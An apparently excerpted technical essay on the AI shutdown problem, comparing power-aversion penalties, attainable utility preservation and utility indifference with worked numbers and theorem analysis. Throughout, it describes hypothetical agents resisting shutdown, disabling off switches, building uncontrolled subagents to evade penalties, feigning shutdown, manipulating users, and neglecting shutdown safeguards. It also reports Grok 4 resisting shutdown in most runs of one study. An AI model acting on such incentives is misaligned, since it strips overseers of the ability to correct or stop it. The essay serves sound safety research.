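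With random rewards, a Dreamland of nine states has a power of 0.9, compared with 2/3 for the right room, even though an agent inside Dreamland cannot affect the outside world. The measure depends on which states the designer counts as different and which goals the designer averages over, so a penalty based on it works only if those choices are good.

An agent that accepts shutdown might still seek power in other ways. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) argues that this would probably do limited damage, because people would switch the agent off once they noticed.

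### Charging the agent for the power it holds

The most direct method subtracts a penalty for the agent's power in its current state from its ordinary reward. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend research on "power aversion", in which they include both avoiding power and avoiding gaining more of it than a task needs. They suggest that other models could predict what kinds of power a task will require, and how much, before an agent begins it.

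Penalizing an agent for the power it holds gives it a reason to shut down. Suppose the designer subtracts λ × POWER(s) at every timestep, where λ sets the size of the penalty. In the example above, the penalty is 2λ/3 per timestep in the right room and λ/2 after shutdown, so being off reduces it by λ/6 per timestep. If the agent gains less than that from its work, it will prefer that someone press the button. It would also have a reason to give away any money or access its overseers gave it, because the penalty applies to power however the agent got it.

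A designer could soften the penalty by applying it only to power above a threshold. An agent below the threshold would have no new reason to shut itself down, but also no new reason to accept shutdown, and its ordinary goal may still favor staying on. The threshold would have to be high enough to allow useful work, and an agent with that much power might well be able to prevent others from using its off switch.

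### Charging the agent for changing what it can do

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, penalizes the agent for *changes* in its abilities. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, designed it for cases where people have given the agent a slightly wrong goal and want to correct it later. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment while pursuing the wrong goal, correcting the goal won't undo the damage. The damage also makes many other goals harder to achieve, probably including the one its designers should have given it. So a robot that preserves its ability to pursue a varied set of goals will probably still be able to pursue the right one, even if nobody knows what that is.

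The method uses three formulas:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is the current state and a is the action under consideration.
- R(s, a) is the agent's ordinary reward for taking that action.
- ∅ is the *no-op*, the action of doing nothing.
- i runs over a finite set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. The designer supplies these, and they can be random.
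- Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could get on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then did whatever was best for that goal. The agent doesn't actually pursue the auxiliary goals. It only keeps track of how well it could.
- The vertical bars turn a loss into a positive number, so gains and losses both count.
- λ is the *penalty weight*, a number of zero or more. A higher λ makes the agent more cautious, and at zero the penalty disappears.

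Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the agent could achieve 10 on one and 6 on the other after doing nothing. Some action would change these figures to 7 and 8. The penalty is 3 + 2 = 5, and the scale is 10 + 6 = 16. With a λ of 0.8, the action reduces the agent's reward by 0.8 × 5/16 = 0.25, so an ordinary reward of 1 becomes 0.75.

The agent's total ability in this example falls by only 1, from 16 to 15, but AUP penalizes it for a change of 5, because a gain on one goal doesn't cancel a loss on another, as it would under a penalty on average power. AUP therefore discourages many actions that have nothing to do with gaining power, such as swapping one set of tools for an equally useful set.

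Dividing the penalty by SCALE makes it a proportion of what the agent could achieve by doing nothing, so it doesn't matter whether the auxiliary rewards run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 1,000. If SCALE is unsuitable, the designer can divide by the penalty for some mild action instead.

Choosing λ is harder. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret it as the designer's belief about how wrong the ordinary reward might be, and suggest starting high and lowering it until the agent does useful work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that the original method has no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target and no formal guarantee of how often the agent will do something undesirable. The original method also requires the agent to work out the best course of action for every auxiliary goal. The paper replaces the values calculated for those goals with other scores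 and adjusts λ while the agent is running, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

### What the agent compares its actions with

A penalty on change needs a *baseline*, the situation from which it measures the change. The three obvious choices treat shutdown very differently.

The *starting-state* baseline compares the agent's abilities with those it had at the start. It therefore penalizes the agent even for changes the agent didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Because the agent was running at the start, staying on counts as no change and shutdown counts as a large one. If people try to press the shutdown button, the penalty itself gives the agent a reason to stop them.

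The *inaction* baseline compares the present with a world in which the agent had never acted, which avoids the problem with the clock but creates another. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt carrying it towards disposal. The vase would have broken if the robot had never acted, so the robot incurs a penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. Its best plan is to rescue the vase, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

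The same logic can give the agent a reason to resist shutdown just when people most need to stop it. Suppose the agent causes an accident and its overseers decide to switch it off. Had it never acted, there would have been no accident and nobody would have tried to switch it off. The baseline therefore has the agent still running, and accepting shutdown would take it further from that baseline.

At each timestep, AUP's *stepwise inaction* baseline compares acting now with doing nothing now. If people are about to press the shutdown button, doing nothing leads to shutdown, whatever made them decide to press it. AUP therefore penalizes the agent for interfering, but not for letting them press it.

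The formulas above can give too small a penalty when shutdown is more than one step away. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within the first two timesteps. The only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which earns 1 per timestep. If the agent disables the switch at the first timestep, the penalty should be the whole difference in value between running forever and shutting down, which is 250 at the discount rate of 0.996 used in their experiments. They calculate that the penalty is only 1. The penalty is this small because the value of doing nothing now is calculated as if the agent will then do whatever is best for the auxiliary goal, which is to disable the switch at the second timestep. Waiting therefore appears almost as good for that goal as disabling the switch immediately.

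They solve this by having the agent simulate several timesteps ahead. It compares disabling the switch and then doing nothing with doing nothing throughout. By the end, the agent is running in one simulation and off in the other, so the penalty includes the full difference between them. This requires a good model of the environment. In their tests, agents that learned without such a model disabled the off switch unless λ was above 1.

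### Gains, losses or both

Penalizing an agent for becoming more able to do things may seem odd. An earlier method, relative reachability, penalized the agent only for making states of the world harder to reach, which seems sensible if the aim is to prevent damage.

The trouble is that avoiding shutdown is a gain. Suppose the auxiliary goals are together worth 100 to the agent if it keeps running and nothing if it shuts down. If someone is about to press the button, doing nothing leaves it with 0 and preventing the press leaves it with 100. If nobody is about to press, doing nothing leaves it with 100 and bringing about a press leaves it with 0. The size of the penalty, before scaling and weighting, depends on which changes count:

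| What the penalty counts | Preventing a press that is coming | Causing a press that is not coming |
|---|---|---|
| Losses only | 0 | 100 |
| Gains only | 100 | 0 |
| Gains and losses | 100 | 100 |

An agent penalized only for losing power can hide in the factory to escape correction without penalty. If it is penalized only for gaining power, it can provoke its overseers into switching it off. Turner and colleagues penalize both gains and losses because they want an agent that accepts shutdown but has no reason to shut itself down.

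The two-sided penalty also works when it is uncertain whether the shutdown button will be pressed. In a shutdown-influencing state, the probability of a press is f under Prevent, g under Leave and h under Cause. With the figures above, Leave is worth 100 × (1 − g) to the auxiliary goals. Prevent raises this by 100 × (g − f), and Cause lowers it by 100 × (h − g). If the probabilities are 10%, 50% and 90%, Prevent and Cause each have a penalty of 40, and Leave has none.

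Dividing by SCALE makes the two penalties unequal in other cases. The penalty for Prevent is λ × (g − f)/(1 − g), which grows very large as a press becomes nearly certain. The penalty for Cause is λ × (h − g)/(1 − g), which can never exceed λ. The agent is therefore penalized most for resisting shutdown when people are most likely to press, and an agent that stands to gain more than λ from shutdown will still try to cause it.

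This cap also limits the agent's penalty for switching itself off. That matters because some off switches don't cut the power but only instruct the agent to save its files, stop its processes and exit. Doing nothing would then leave the agent on, so obeying destroys its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal and incurs the full penalty of λ. Something similar happens in Turner and colleagues' test environments, where the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 but ending the episode incurs a penalty of λ, so when λ is above 1 the agent never finishes the task. An agent that had to carry out its own shutdown would likewise refuse unless it valued obeying at more than λ.

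A designer can avoid this by making shutdown the result of doing nothing, for instance with a switch that cuts the power directly or a program that exits unless the agent actively keeps it open. The agent is then penalized for trying to stay on, even if nobody wants it off. For example, a robot that must plug itself in to keep its battery from running out is penalized for doing so. AUP favors whatever would happen if the agent did nothing, which matches what people want only if they have arranged things that way.

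### Power held by systems the agent creates

These penalties depend on what the agent itself can do, so they may not count the power of anything it builds. Suppose an agent builds a machine that pursues the agent's ordinary goal and ignores all further instructions. The agent can't use the machine for its auxiliary goals, so its ability to achieve them may hardly change. The penalty is then small or zero, even though the machine may gather as much money and computing power as it can. If the machine did take orders, the agent could use it for its auxiliary goals, and the penalty would be larger. The penalty can therefore push the agent towards building machines that neither it nor anyone else controls.

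*Tackling the subagent problem*, a set of preliminary notes, describes creating a powerful subagent as a general way for an AI to get around restrictions. A subagent that takes over would serve many of the goals an AI could have, and creating one can evade rules that limit the AI's own use of resources or confine it to one place. An obvious fix is to define what counts as a subagent and penalize the agent for the subagent's power too. According to the notes, this is very hard because an imperfect definition gives the agent a reason to create something that falls just outside it.

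Another repair would avoid the definition by measuring the power of every system in the agent's surroundings. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that models could evaluate the power of other agents and identify those gaining more than they need. A designer could penalize the agent for any increase in another system's power that would not have happened had the agent done nothing. This would cover the machine in the example whether or not anyone called it a subagent. But it would also penalize the agent for teaching people, curing them or building them useful tools, because these make someone more powerful. To exempt such help, the designer would have to specify whose power may grow and by how much. The designer would also have to detect power in systems that the agent may have built to look harmless. Turner, who developed AUP, says that his thesis offers no approach that reliably prevents AI agents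 from seeking power.

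## Which conditions a power-averse agent meets

A power-averse agent breaks different conditions of the shutdown theorems depending on whether the penalty applies to the power it holds or to the actions that change its power. Turner introduced AUP before the theorems appeared, and Thornley considers agents that dislike tampering with the button but does not consider penalties on power. The verdicts and worked numbers below are therefore inferences from Turner's and Thornley's definitions, and neither has endorsed them.

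### A penalty on holding power

Consider an agent that maximizes expected utility. In each state it gets a reward minus a penalty, which is λ times the power it holds there. The score of a trajectory is the total over all its states. This agent meets all six conditions of the First Theorem:

- *Option Set Independence.* Every trajectory has a fixed score, so the agent ranks any two lotteries the same way whatever else it could choose. An extra option may give it more power in its current state, but that raises the penalty equally for every lottery on offer.
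- *Backward Induction.* The penalty affects how the agent scores future states. It doesn't stop the agent from looking ahead to them.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.* Trajectories that differ only in whether the agent chose Prevent, Leave or Cause pass through the same states. They contain the same rewards and the same amounts of power, so they have the same score.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, Transitivity and Better Chances.* Any agent that ranks lotteries by their average score meets all three.

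The First Theorem therefore applies in full. The penalty may change whether the agent prefers to stay on or shut down, but the agent will act on whichever preference it has.

Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and gives it 8 units of power, while shutdown is worth 0 and gives it none. (Turner and colleagues' measure gives an agent some power even after shutdown, but only the difference in power between the two outcomes matters here.) Carrying on then scores 10 − 8λ and shutdown scores 0. The agent prefers to carry on and chooses Prevent if λ is below 1.25, and it prefers shutdown and chooses Cause if λ is above 1.25. It is indifferent only when λ is exactly 1.25.

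Suppose the chance of a press is 10% under Prevent, 60% under Leave and 90% under Cause. With a λ of 1, carrying on scores 2, so the three actions score 1.8, 0.8 and 0.2. With a λ of 1.5, carrying on scores −2, so they score −1.8, −0.8 and −0.2. No value of λ makes Leave better than both other actions. At 1.25 all three score 0, so the agent might still tamper by chance.

The designer couldn't rely on a weight of 1.25 for long anyway. If the next task is worth 12 and involves the same amount of power, the agent is indifferent at 1.5 and will choose Prevent at 1.25. The designer would have to reset the weight whenever the agent changed its estimate of what it could achieve.

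The penalty doesn't help with the Second Theorem either. The agent gives every lottery a score, so it has no preferential gaps and meets Completeness. Without the penalty, the fact-discovering agent with six short and six long trajectories ranks a short and a long one equally in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. If a long trajectory involves holding more power, and the penalty for this is worth 2 facts, the agent ranks a long trajectory with five facts equally with a short one with three. Only 4 pairs are then ties, because the long trajectories with zero or one fact rank below every short one, and the agent has a preference in the other 32.

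The penalty mainly changes the direction of these preferences. They were evenly split, but the agent now prefers the long trajectory in 6 pairs and the short one in 26. A penalty worth 2.5 facts would leave no ties, and one worth more than 5 facts would make the agent prefer the short trajectory in every pair. Raising this penalty to stop an agent from resisting shutdown will therefore often produce an agent that seeks shutdown.

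### A penalty on changing power

AUP penalizes an action for changing what the agent can do, compared with doing nothing. Two trajectories can therefore pass through the same states but have different scores if the agent tampered with the button, and was penalized for it, in only one of them. This breaks Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

Keep the same values and probabilities, and let the 8 units of power stand for how well the agent could pursue its auxiliary goals if it kept running. Suppose also that doing nothing amounts to choosing Leave. The agent then has a 40% chance of staying on, so its expected ability is 3.2. Prevent raises this to 7.2, a change of 4, and Cause lowers it to 0.8, a change of 2.4. Leaving out AUP's scaling step for now, the actions score as follows:

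- Prevent scores 9 − 4λ.
- Leave scores 4.
- Cause scores 1 − 2.4λ.

Leave always beats Cause, and it beats Prevent whenever λ is above 1.25. The table compares the two kinds of penalty.

| Penalty and weight | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding power, λ = 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Prevent |
| Holding power, λ = 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Holding power, λ = 1.5 | −1.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | Cause |
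| Changing power, λ = 1 | 5 | 4 | −1.4 | Prevent |
| Changing power, λ = 1.25 | 4 | 4 | −2 | Prevent or Leave |
| Changing power, λ = 1.5 | 3 | 4 | −2.6 | Leave |
| Changing power, λ = 10 | −31 | 4 | −23 | Leave |

Both kinds of penalty have their turning point at a weight of 1.25, where the penalty on 8 units of power equals the 10 that the agent gains by carrying on. Above that weight, an agent penalized for holding power has a reason to get rid of it. An AUP agent has no such reason, because it would also incur a penalty for giving its power up. With AUP, the designer can therefore choose any weight above 1.25 instead of having to hit a single point.

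The proof of the First Theorem fails here because the agent cares how it reached an outcome. When λ is 1.5, carrying on scores 10 after Leave but 4 after Prevent. After either action, the agent would still rather carry on than shut down. It leaves the button alone only because the penalty for Prevent outweighs the better chance of carrying on.

The safe range for the weight λ therefore depends on how much the agent stands to gain. If carrying on is worth 1,000, Prevent scores 900 − 4λ and Leave scores 400, so λ must exceed 125. A weight of 2, which is ample for the original task, would be far too low here. The agent breaks Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation at any weight above zero, but it avoids tampering only if the weight is large enough.

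AUP scales the penalty by dividing it by the agent's ability after doing nothing. That ability is 3.2 here, so Prevent scores 9 − 1.25λ and the weight λ must exceed 4. In general, the weight must exceed the value of carrying on multiplied by the chance of staying on under Leave. Any weight above 10 is therefore enough for a task worth 10, however likely a press is. The required weight still rises in proportion to the value of the task.

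### Whether comparing with inaction breaks another condition

AUP compares each action with doing nothing, so an agent's ranking of two actions might seem to depend on a third action. If it does, AUP would also break Option Set Independence.

As Turner defines the method, removing Cause from the list of options doesn't change how the agent compares Prevent with Leave. Turner assumes that the agent can always do nothing, and the formula gives each action in each state a fixed penalty.

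A designer could break the condition by measuring the penalty from whichever available option counts as the default. Suppose Leave is the default when it is available and Cause is the default otherwise. With a λ of 1.5, Prevent scores 3 and Cause scores −2.6 when all three options are available. If Leave is unavailable, Cause has no penalty and scores 1. Prevent is now penalized for changing the agent's ability by 6.4, from 0.8 under Cause to 7.2, and scores −0.6. Removing Leave therefore switches the agent's preference from Prevent to Cause.

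A defender of Option Set Independence could reply that these are different lotteries. A trajectory includes the states the agent passes through, and a state in which inaction probably leads to a press differs from one in which it doesn't. The reply works if the description of a state includes what would happen if the agent did nothing. The drawback is that anyone can defend almost any pattern of choice by adding enough detail to the outcomes. Whether the reply succeeds matters little for AUP, because the penalty on tampering already puts the agent outside the scope of the First Theorem.

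### What a patient agent would still give up

The Third Theorem also requires Pareto Indifference, under which only the utilities and the time of a button press matter. A power-averse agent meets this condition if the utilities count discovered facts minus penalties, but breaks it if they count only the facts, because when the facts are equal it prefers the trajectory with less power or less tampering.

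Breaking the condition in the narrower sense should reassure a designer little, because the theorem applies again once the utilities include the penalties. A power-averse agent still has complete and transitive preferences. If it is also patient about its net utility, the Third Theorem implies that it will sometimes give up some of that utility to avoid or cause shutdown.

The fact-finding agent illustrates how the two penalties affect what an agent would give up. An agent that values present and future facts equally would give up as many as 100 facts now to avoid shutdown and find 101 later. If it incurred a penalty worth 60 facts for the power it holds during the extra timestep, staying on would be worth 41 facts, and it would give up at most 40. If the penalty were worth 130 facts, staying on would be worth −29, and the agent would give up as many as 28 facts to ensure shutdown.

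With a penalty for tampering instead, the agent would likewise give up at most 40 facts if the penalty were 60. A penalty of 130 facts would stop it from resisting shutdown, but wouldn't give it a reason to seek shutdown. The Third Theorem still applies to this agent. The penalty is just larger than what the agent would gain by tampering, at least until it finds a way to discover more than 130 facts.

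### Aversions that are too narrow or too weak

These examples assume that the designer can write the penalty into the agent's utility function. Developers of current AI systems would more likely have to instill the aversion through training. In the 2025 paper, Thornley calls the aim of making agents consistently averse to resisting shutdown "Reliable Aversion", and describes it as a good target that developers may miss. The 2024 paper gives two ways a trained aversion could fall short.

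Training an agent not to tamper with its shutdown button might teach it too narrow a lesson. Suppose developers give an agent less reward whenever it blocks someone's path to the button, until it reliably lets the person through. The agent may have learned to avoid tampering in general, or only to avoid standing in the way. A capable agent has many other ways to tamper with the button, such as making threats or getting another agent to block it. Developers could train against each of these and still end up with an agent that avoids only those methods. Thornley argues that nobody understands AI systems well enough to tell which lesson an agent has learned, and that a patient agent may go to great lengths to find a method the developers missed.

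The concept is also hard to teach because it depends on what people want. For example, avoiding shutdown counts as resistance if the agent does it by manipulating its user, but not if it does it by satisfying them.

An aversion could cover every method and still be too weak. Developers see only how it holds up against the temptations in training. After deployment, the agent might find an opportunity to achieve far more than it could before, and the aversion might no longer outweigh the gain. The same problem arises in the example of the task worth 1,000, except that the developers of a trained agent can't look up the aversion's weight.

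The best reply to the worry about narrowness is that AUP doesn't need a list of forbidden methods. It penalizes a decoy button, a threat and a misleading argument alike, because each leaves the agent more able to pursue its auxiliary goals than doing nothing would. Turner found that five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to make agents cautious in small grid worlds.

This reply has two weaknesses. First, AUP can't distinguish manipulating a user from satisfying one. If good work lowers the chance of a press from 60% to 10%, the agent incurs the same penalty as for choosing Prevent. Thornley worried that a learned definition would be too narrow, but this one is too broad. Second, the agent must predict how each action will affect its abilities. Turner's planning agents had perfect models of their grid worlds and looked nine timesteps ahead. An agent in the wider world would have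 to learn its model, and that model could fail to cover an unfamiliar kind of tampering, just as a learned aversion could. And if shutdown were fifty timesteps away, looking only nine ahead could make the penalty for resisting it much too small.

Wider testing could also reduce the worry. *ShutdownMod* inserts shutdown requests at different points in recordings of existing tasks, so testers can draw new situations from each new benchmark instead of relying on a few fixed scenarios, which can leak into a model's training data. An agent that complies in thousands of varied tasks is less likely to have learned a rule about one button. But such tests can't rule out that an agent will resist by a method that only becomes available later, or that it behaves well because it recognizes a test.

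A designer can keep the penalty from being too weak by limiting what the agent stands to gain. If no task is worth more than 1,000 and staying on always involves at least 8 units of power, any weight above 125 is enough in the unscaled example. But the same weight applies to ordinary work. An action that earns 10 but changes the agent's abilities by 0.1 would incur a penalty of more than 12, so the agent wouldn't take it. The cap also has to limit what the agent values, which is difficult to guarantee if training may have given it the wrong goal. The designer could avoid choosing a number by ranking obedience above any amount of reward, though that has its own problems.

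Some evidence suggests that stronger instructions reduce resistance to shutdown. Thorstad reports that in a study by Schlatter and colleagues, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when clearly told to allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task. When the instructions gave shutdown priority over all other instructions, the rate fell to 2%. Thorstad also notes that most of the thirteen models showed little resistance. But the study tested instructions, and it doesn't show whether a trained aversion would hold when an agent had much more to gain.

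Thornley's position allows that power aversion could be part of a solution. The 2025 paper notes that even a weak and patchy aversion gives an agent a slight reason not to resist shutdown. That could be enough for an agent that never gives anything up to change when it shuts down, provided that resisting has no other advantage, but it may make no difference to an agent that strongly prefers to stay on.

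### Defining power-seeking as resistance to shutdown

Another line of work examines only whether an agent shuts down, not what it prefers. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna choose a set of "safe states" that an agent can't leave once it enters them, the simplest example being switched off. An agent counts as non-power-seeking if it ends up in one of these states. They then ask whether an agent that shuts down in one environment would still do so in a slightly different one, which matters because developers test agents in one setting and use them in another.

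Their first result concerns agents that nearly maximize a known reward function. Suppose every agent whose total reward in the original environment is within ε of the best possible reaches a safe state within N timesteps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every agent within ε/2 of the best possible reaches a safe state within N + 1 timesteps on average. Two environments are similar if each state in one has a close counterpart in the other, where the same actions earn similar rewards and lead to similar states.

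The result requires that no unsafe state closely resemble a safe one. Gunter and colleagues show how an agent can "play dead" when this condition fails. They replace shutdown with a state that looks almost identical, except that the agent can try to wake up and has a tiny chance of succeeding at each timestep. However small this change to the environment is, every nearly optimal agent enters the false shutdown, waits there and eventually resumes its work, without ever reaching a safe state. Similarly, some digital organisms have evolved to play dead in experiments.

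The second result drops the assumption that the agent is nearly optimal and covers agents with fixed behavior, including language models. For a language model, a state is the model's internal representation of its input, and an action is a token (a word or part of a word). A language model has some chance of producing almost any output, so the result is about the probability that it eventually shuts down.

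Gunter and colleagues prove a limit on how fast this probability can fall as the environment changes. With a single safe state, it falls by less than n(n + 1) times the size of the change, where n reflects how long the agent usually takes to shut down. If the agent has the same chance of shutting down at every timestep, n is the average number of timesteps it takes to shut down.

For an agent that takes 10 timesteps on average, n(n + 1) is 110, so a change of size 0.001 could reduce its chance of shutting down by at most 11 percentage points. For an agent that takes 100 timesteps, n(n + 1) is 10,100, and the limit for the same change is more than 100 percentage points, so it rules nothing out. These limits hold only for sufficiently small changes, and the paper acknowledges that the permitted changes may be too small to be useful. The change could be larger for more capable models, because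 if a model can tell a test from real use, its internal representations of the two will probably be further apart.

The definition of safety is also very weak. Gunter and colleagues point out that adding a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown at every timestep would make any environment "safe", because every agent would eventually shut down. An agent could resist shutdown for most of that time and do serious harm. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) set a stricter standard called "shutdown instructability", which requires an agent to obey every shutdown request, prompt requests when they are needed, and shut down harmlessly. Gunter and colleagues note that their definition requires only eventual shutdown, though a designer could choose to count only harmless shutdowns as safe.

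Other accounts of power leave open whether an agent that avoids power will accept shutdown. Turner and colleagues conclude that the two are linked for most reward functions, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* notes that this result relies on modeling shutdown as a state with no way out. In the example above, whether the agent accepts shutdown depends on the kind of penalty and its weight. Gunter and colleagues define non-power-seeking so that an agent that never shuts down cannot qualify. Their theorems are therefore about whether shutdown behavior is stable, and provide no evidence that aversion to money, influence or computing power would produce it.

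The definition also includes agents that few people would want. An agent whose penalty for holding power has a weight above 1.25 qualifies because it tries to bring about its own shutdown. Gunter and colleagues discuss a similar design by Martin and others that gives shutdown a reward of zero and every other state a negative reward. They consider this agent fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down as soon as it can. An agent that spends a year gathering money and copying itself to other servers would also qualify if it then switched itself off. A designer could exclude it by counting shutdown as safe only if the agent leaves no remote subagents running, but Gunter and colleagues concede that subagents may be hard to measure in practice.

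## Utility indifference and Option Set Independence

Utility indifference compensates an agent for shutdown, so designers don't need a penalty large enough to outweigh its incentive to stay on. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the idea in a technical report. *Utility indifference*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, describes it as the first technical proposal for solving any part of the corrigibility problem.

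The idea has since grown into a family of methods, and Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) list three aims for them in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. The first is to make an agent's rewards depend on some event without giving the agent a reason to manipulate that event. The second is to make the agent act as if the event could never happen. The third is to make the agent switch from one reward function to another as if it hadn't seen the change coming. Compensation for shutdown is meant to remove the reason to manipulate the button. It also makes the agent act as if nobody will ever press the button, which causes several of the problems below.

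### The compensation formula

Soares and colleagues combine two utility functions. U_N scores normal operation, and U_S scores how well the agent shuts down. As before, the agent acts once (a₁), makes an observation that shows whether anyone has pressed the button (o) and acts again (a₂). Its overall utility is:

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody pressed the button

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody pressed it

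f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The correcting term f has two parts:

- The *bonus*, E[U_N | no press; a₁], is what the agent would expect from normal operation if nobody pressed the button. It removes the reason to prevent a press.
- The *penalty*, E[U_S | press; a₁], is what the agent expects to earn by shutting down well. Subtracting it removes the reason to cause a press.

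Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and an orderly shutdown is worth 3. The correcting term f is then 7, so shutting down after a press is worth 3 + 7 = 10. The agent still has a reason to obey, because its second action doesn't affect f. If ignoring the press scores 0 on U_S, the agent gets only 0 + 7 = 7.

With this formula, the expected utility of a₁ is what a₁ would be worth if nobody pressed the button. In the earlier example, a fixed reward for shutdown kept the agent honest only within a narrow range. With compensation, the honest action scores 10 and the two manipulative ones score 9 whatever the chance of a press, so the agent chooses the honest one. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will never accept any loss on U_N to change that chance.

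The agent has to calculate the payment itself because its prospects change. If it won the lottery, normal operation would become more valuable and a payment fixed in advance would be too small. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows how precise a fixed payment would have to be by simulating an agent that runs a car factory, where people eventually press a button to stop the production of petrol cars. Each petrol car gives the agent a reward of 2 before the press and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always gives 1. The agent can give up one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later press, and without a payment it lobbies for a later one. Raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2 stops the lobbying. At 1.5 the agent still lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier one.

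### Why the ranking depends on the options

The formula sets the value of shutdown equal to that of the best available way to carry on, so shutdown's place in the agent's ranking depends on which other options are available. Suppose the best way to carry on is worth 8. Shutdown is then also worth 8, and the agent is indifferent between the two. If a way to carry on that is worth 12 is added, the value of shutdown rises to 12, and the agent now prefers shutdown to the option worth 8. This breaks Option Set Independence, because adding a third option has changed the agent's preference between the original two.

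The agent still ranks each set of options completely, since every option in the set has a number. Its rankings are inconsistent only between sets. *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues that an agent with fixed preferences can't be indifferent between shutdown and each of two continuations if it prefers one continuation to the other, and concludes that the agent's preferences must have a gap. Compensation instead avoids the contradiction by changing shutdown's number from set to set, so that shutdown never ties with both continuations at once.

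This is also how the agent avoids the Second Theorem. Thornley's fact-finding agent had few ties between outcomes because its ranking was fixed. A compensated agent is indifferent to the shutdown button being pressed whether it would otherwise discover two facts or five, no matter how finely it distinguishes between results.

Under the First Theorem, an agent reliably tampers with the shutdown button only if it has a preference between U, the lottery it expects without a press, and P, the lottery it expects with one. In a shutdown-influencing state, the agent's prospects if it keeps running are the same after all three actions, so its bonus is too. The compensated agent values U and P equally, so it has no such preference.

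### Ties when tampering is free

When tampering uses no resources, a compensated agent is indifferent between Prevent, Leave and Cause. It may leave the button alone but has no reason to, and if it chose among the three at random, it would tamper two times in three.

Holtman's simulation produces the same tie. At one timestep, the agent can press the button or disable it, and either action multiplies that timestep's car production by a set factor. With a factor of 0.99, the agent leaves the button alone. With a factor of 1, leaving it, pressing it and disabling it are equally good. With a factor of 1.01, the agent either presses or disables it, because the compensation makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed but doesn't cancel other benefits of tampering, such as the extra cars.

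Holtman therefore relies on physical design to make tampering take resources. For example, the agent could follow its normal goal only while it receives signed messages from a control center, and people would press the "button" by stopping the messages. To disable the button, the agent would have to crack the encryption or attack the center. The resources this takes break the tie in favor of leaving the button alone, unless tampering brings a larger gain elsewhere.

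### Equipment and instructions

The penalty term has a damaging side effect. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software to control heavy construction machinery. Making the machines stop when someone presses the button takes a little extra work. Suppose that skipping this work raises the value of normal operation from 10 to 11 but lowers the value of shutdown from 0 to −1,000, because the machines would keep going. After a press, the agent's utility is:

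- with the stop function, 0 + (10 − 0) = 10
- without it, −1,000 + (11 + 1,000) = 11

The formula fully compensates the agent for making its own shutdown go badly. The agent will therefore skip the work that keeps shutdown safe if doing so gains it 1 unit of utility, however disastrous pressing the shutdown button would then be. For the same reason, it will neglect its own shutdown code and the shutdown behavior of any subagents it builds if that gains it utility.

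Soares and colleagues consider this hard to fix. An agent that acts exactly like a maximizer of U_N until someone presses the button can't also make sacrifices to prepare for a press. Telling it to preserve its shutdown behavior above all else might instead lead it to use vast resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down.

Holtman replies that the problem comes partly from the model, which assumes that nothing in the world can change the agent's utility function. When Holtman puts the reward function inside the simulated world, the agent has a reason to protect it, including the part that governs shutdown, because a successor with a different function would do worse by the agent's current standards. This reason doesn't extend to protecting equipment. In one simulation, the factory will lose its ability to make electric cars at the tenth timestep unless the agent gives up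 one car at the third. The compensated agent doesn't give up the car. People press the button after the sixth timestep, and by the tenth the agent is idle.

A compensated agent also has no reason to ensure that people give the right instructions. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt describe a system whose user would be better off shutting it down half the time. Without manipulation, the user asks for shutdown exactly when it is needed. Manipulating the user increases the system's ordinary reward but sometimes stops the user from asking. A utility-indifferent system manipulates the user and then obeys whatever instruction it gets. The user's utility is −1/4 on average, compared with 0 for shutting the system down. Compensating the system for shutdown doesn't prevent the manipulation, because the system isn't trying to avoid shutdown.

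Carey and Everitt suggest adding methods that help people give better instructions, such as training a system to explain the consequences of its plans or having AI advisers debate them. These methods would have to give the system a reason to inform people, because compensation does not.

### Distorted bets

A compensated agent makes decisions as if nobody will press the button. In Holtman's factory example, the agent interrupts production just before someone presses the button to improve the petrol line, although it will never use the improvement. Holtman accepts this waste for the sake of safety.

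The original formula creates a more dangerous distortion. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the bet has an expected value of 5. Suppose the agent builds a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button now stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value of normal operation given no press is 10. The formula also gives the agent 10 after tails. Building the arm therefore seems to double the value of the bet, although the coin is no more likely to land heads.

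An agent like this would take wild gambles and arrange to have itself switched off whenever it lost. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing harm after bad luck so that someone would press it. If people were likely to shut it down after what it regarded as good news, it would also have a reason to dissuade them.

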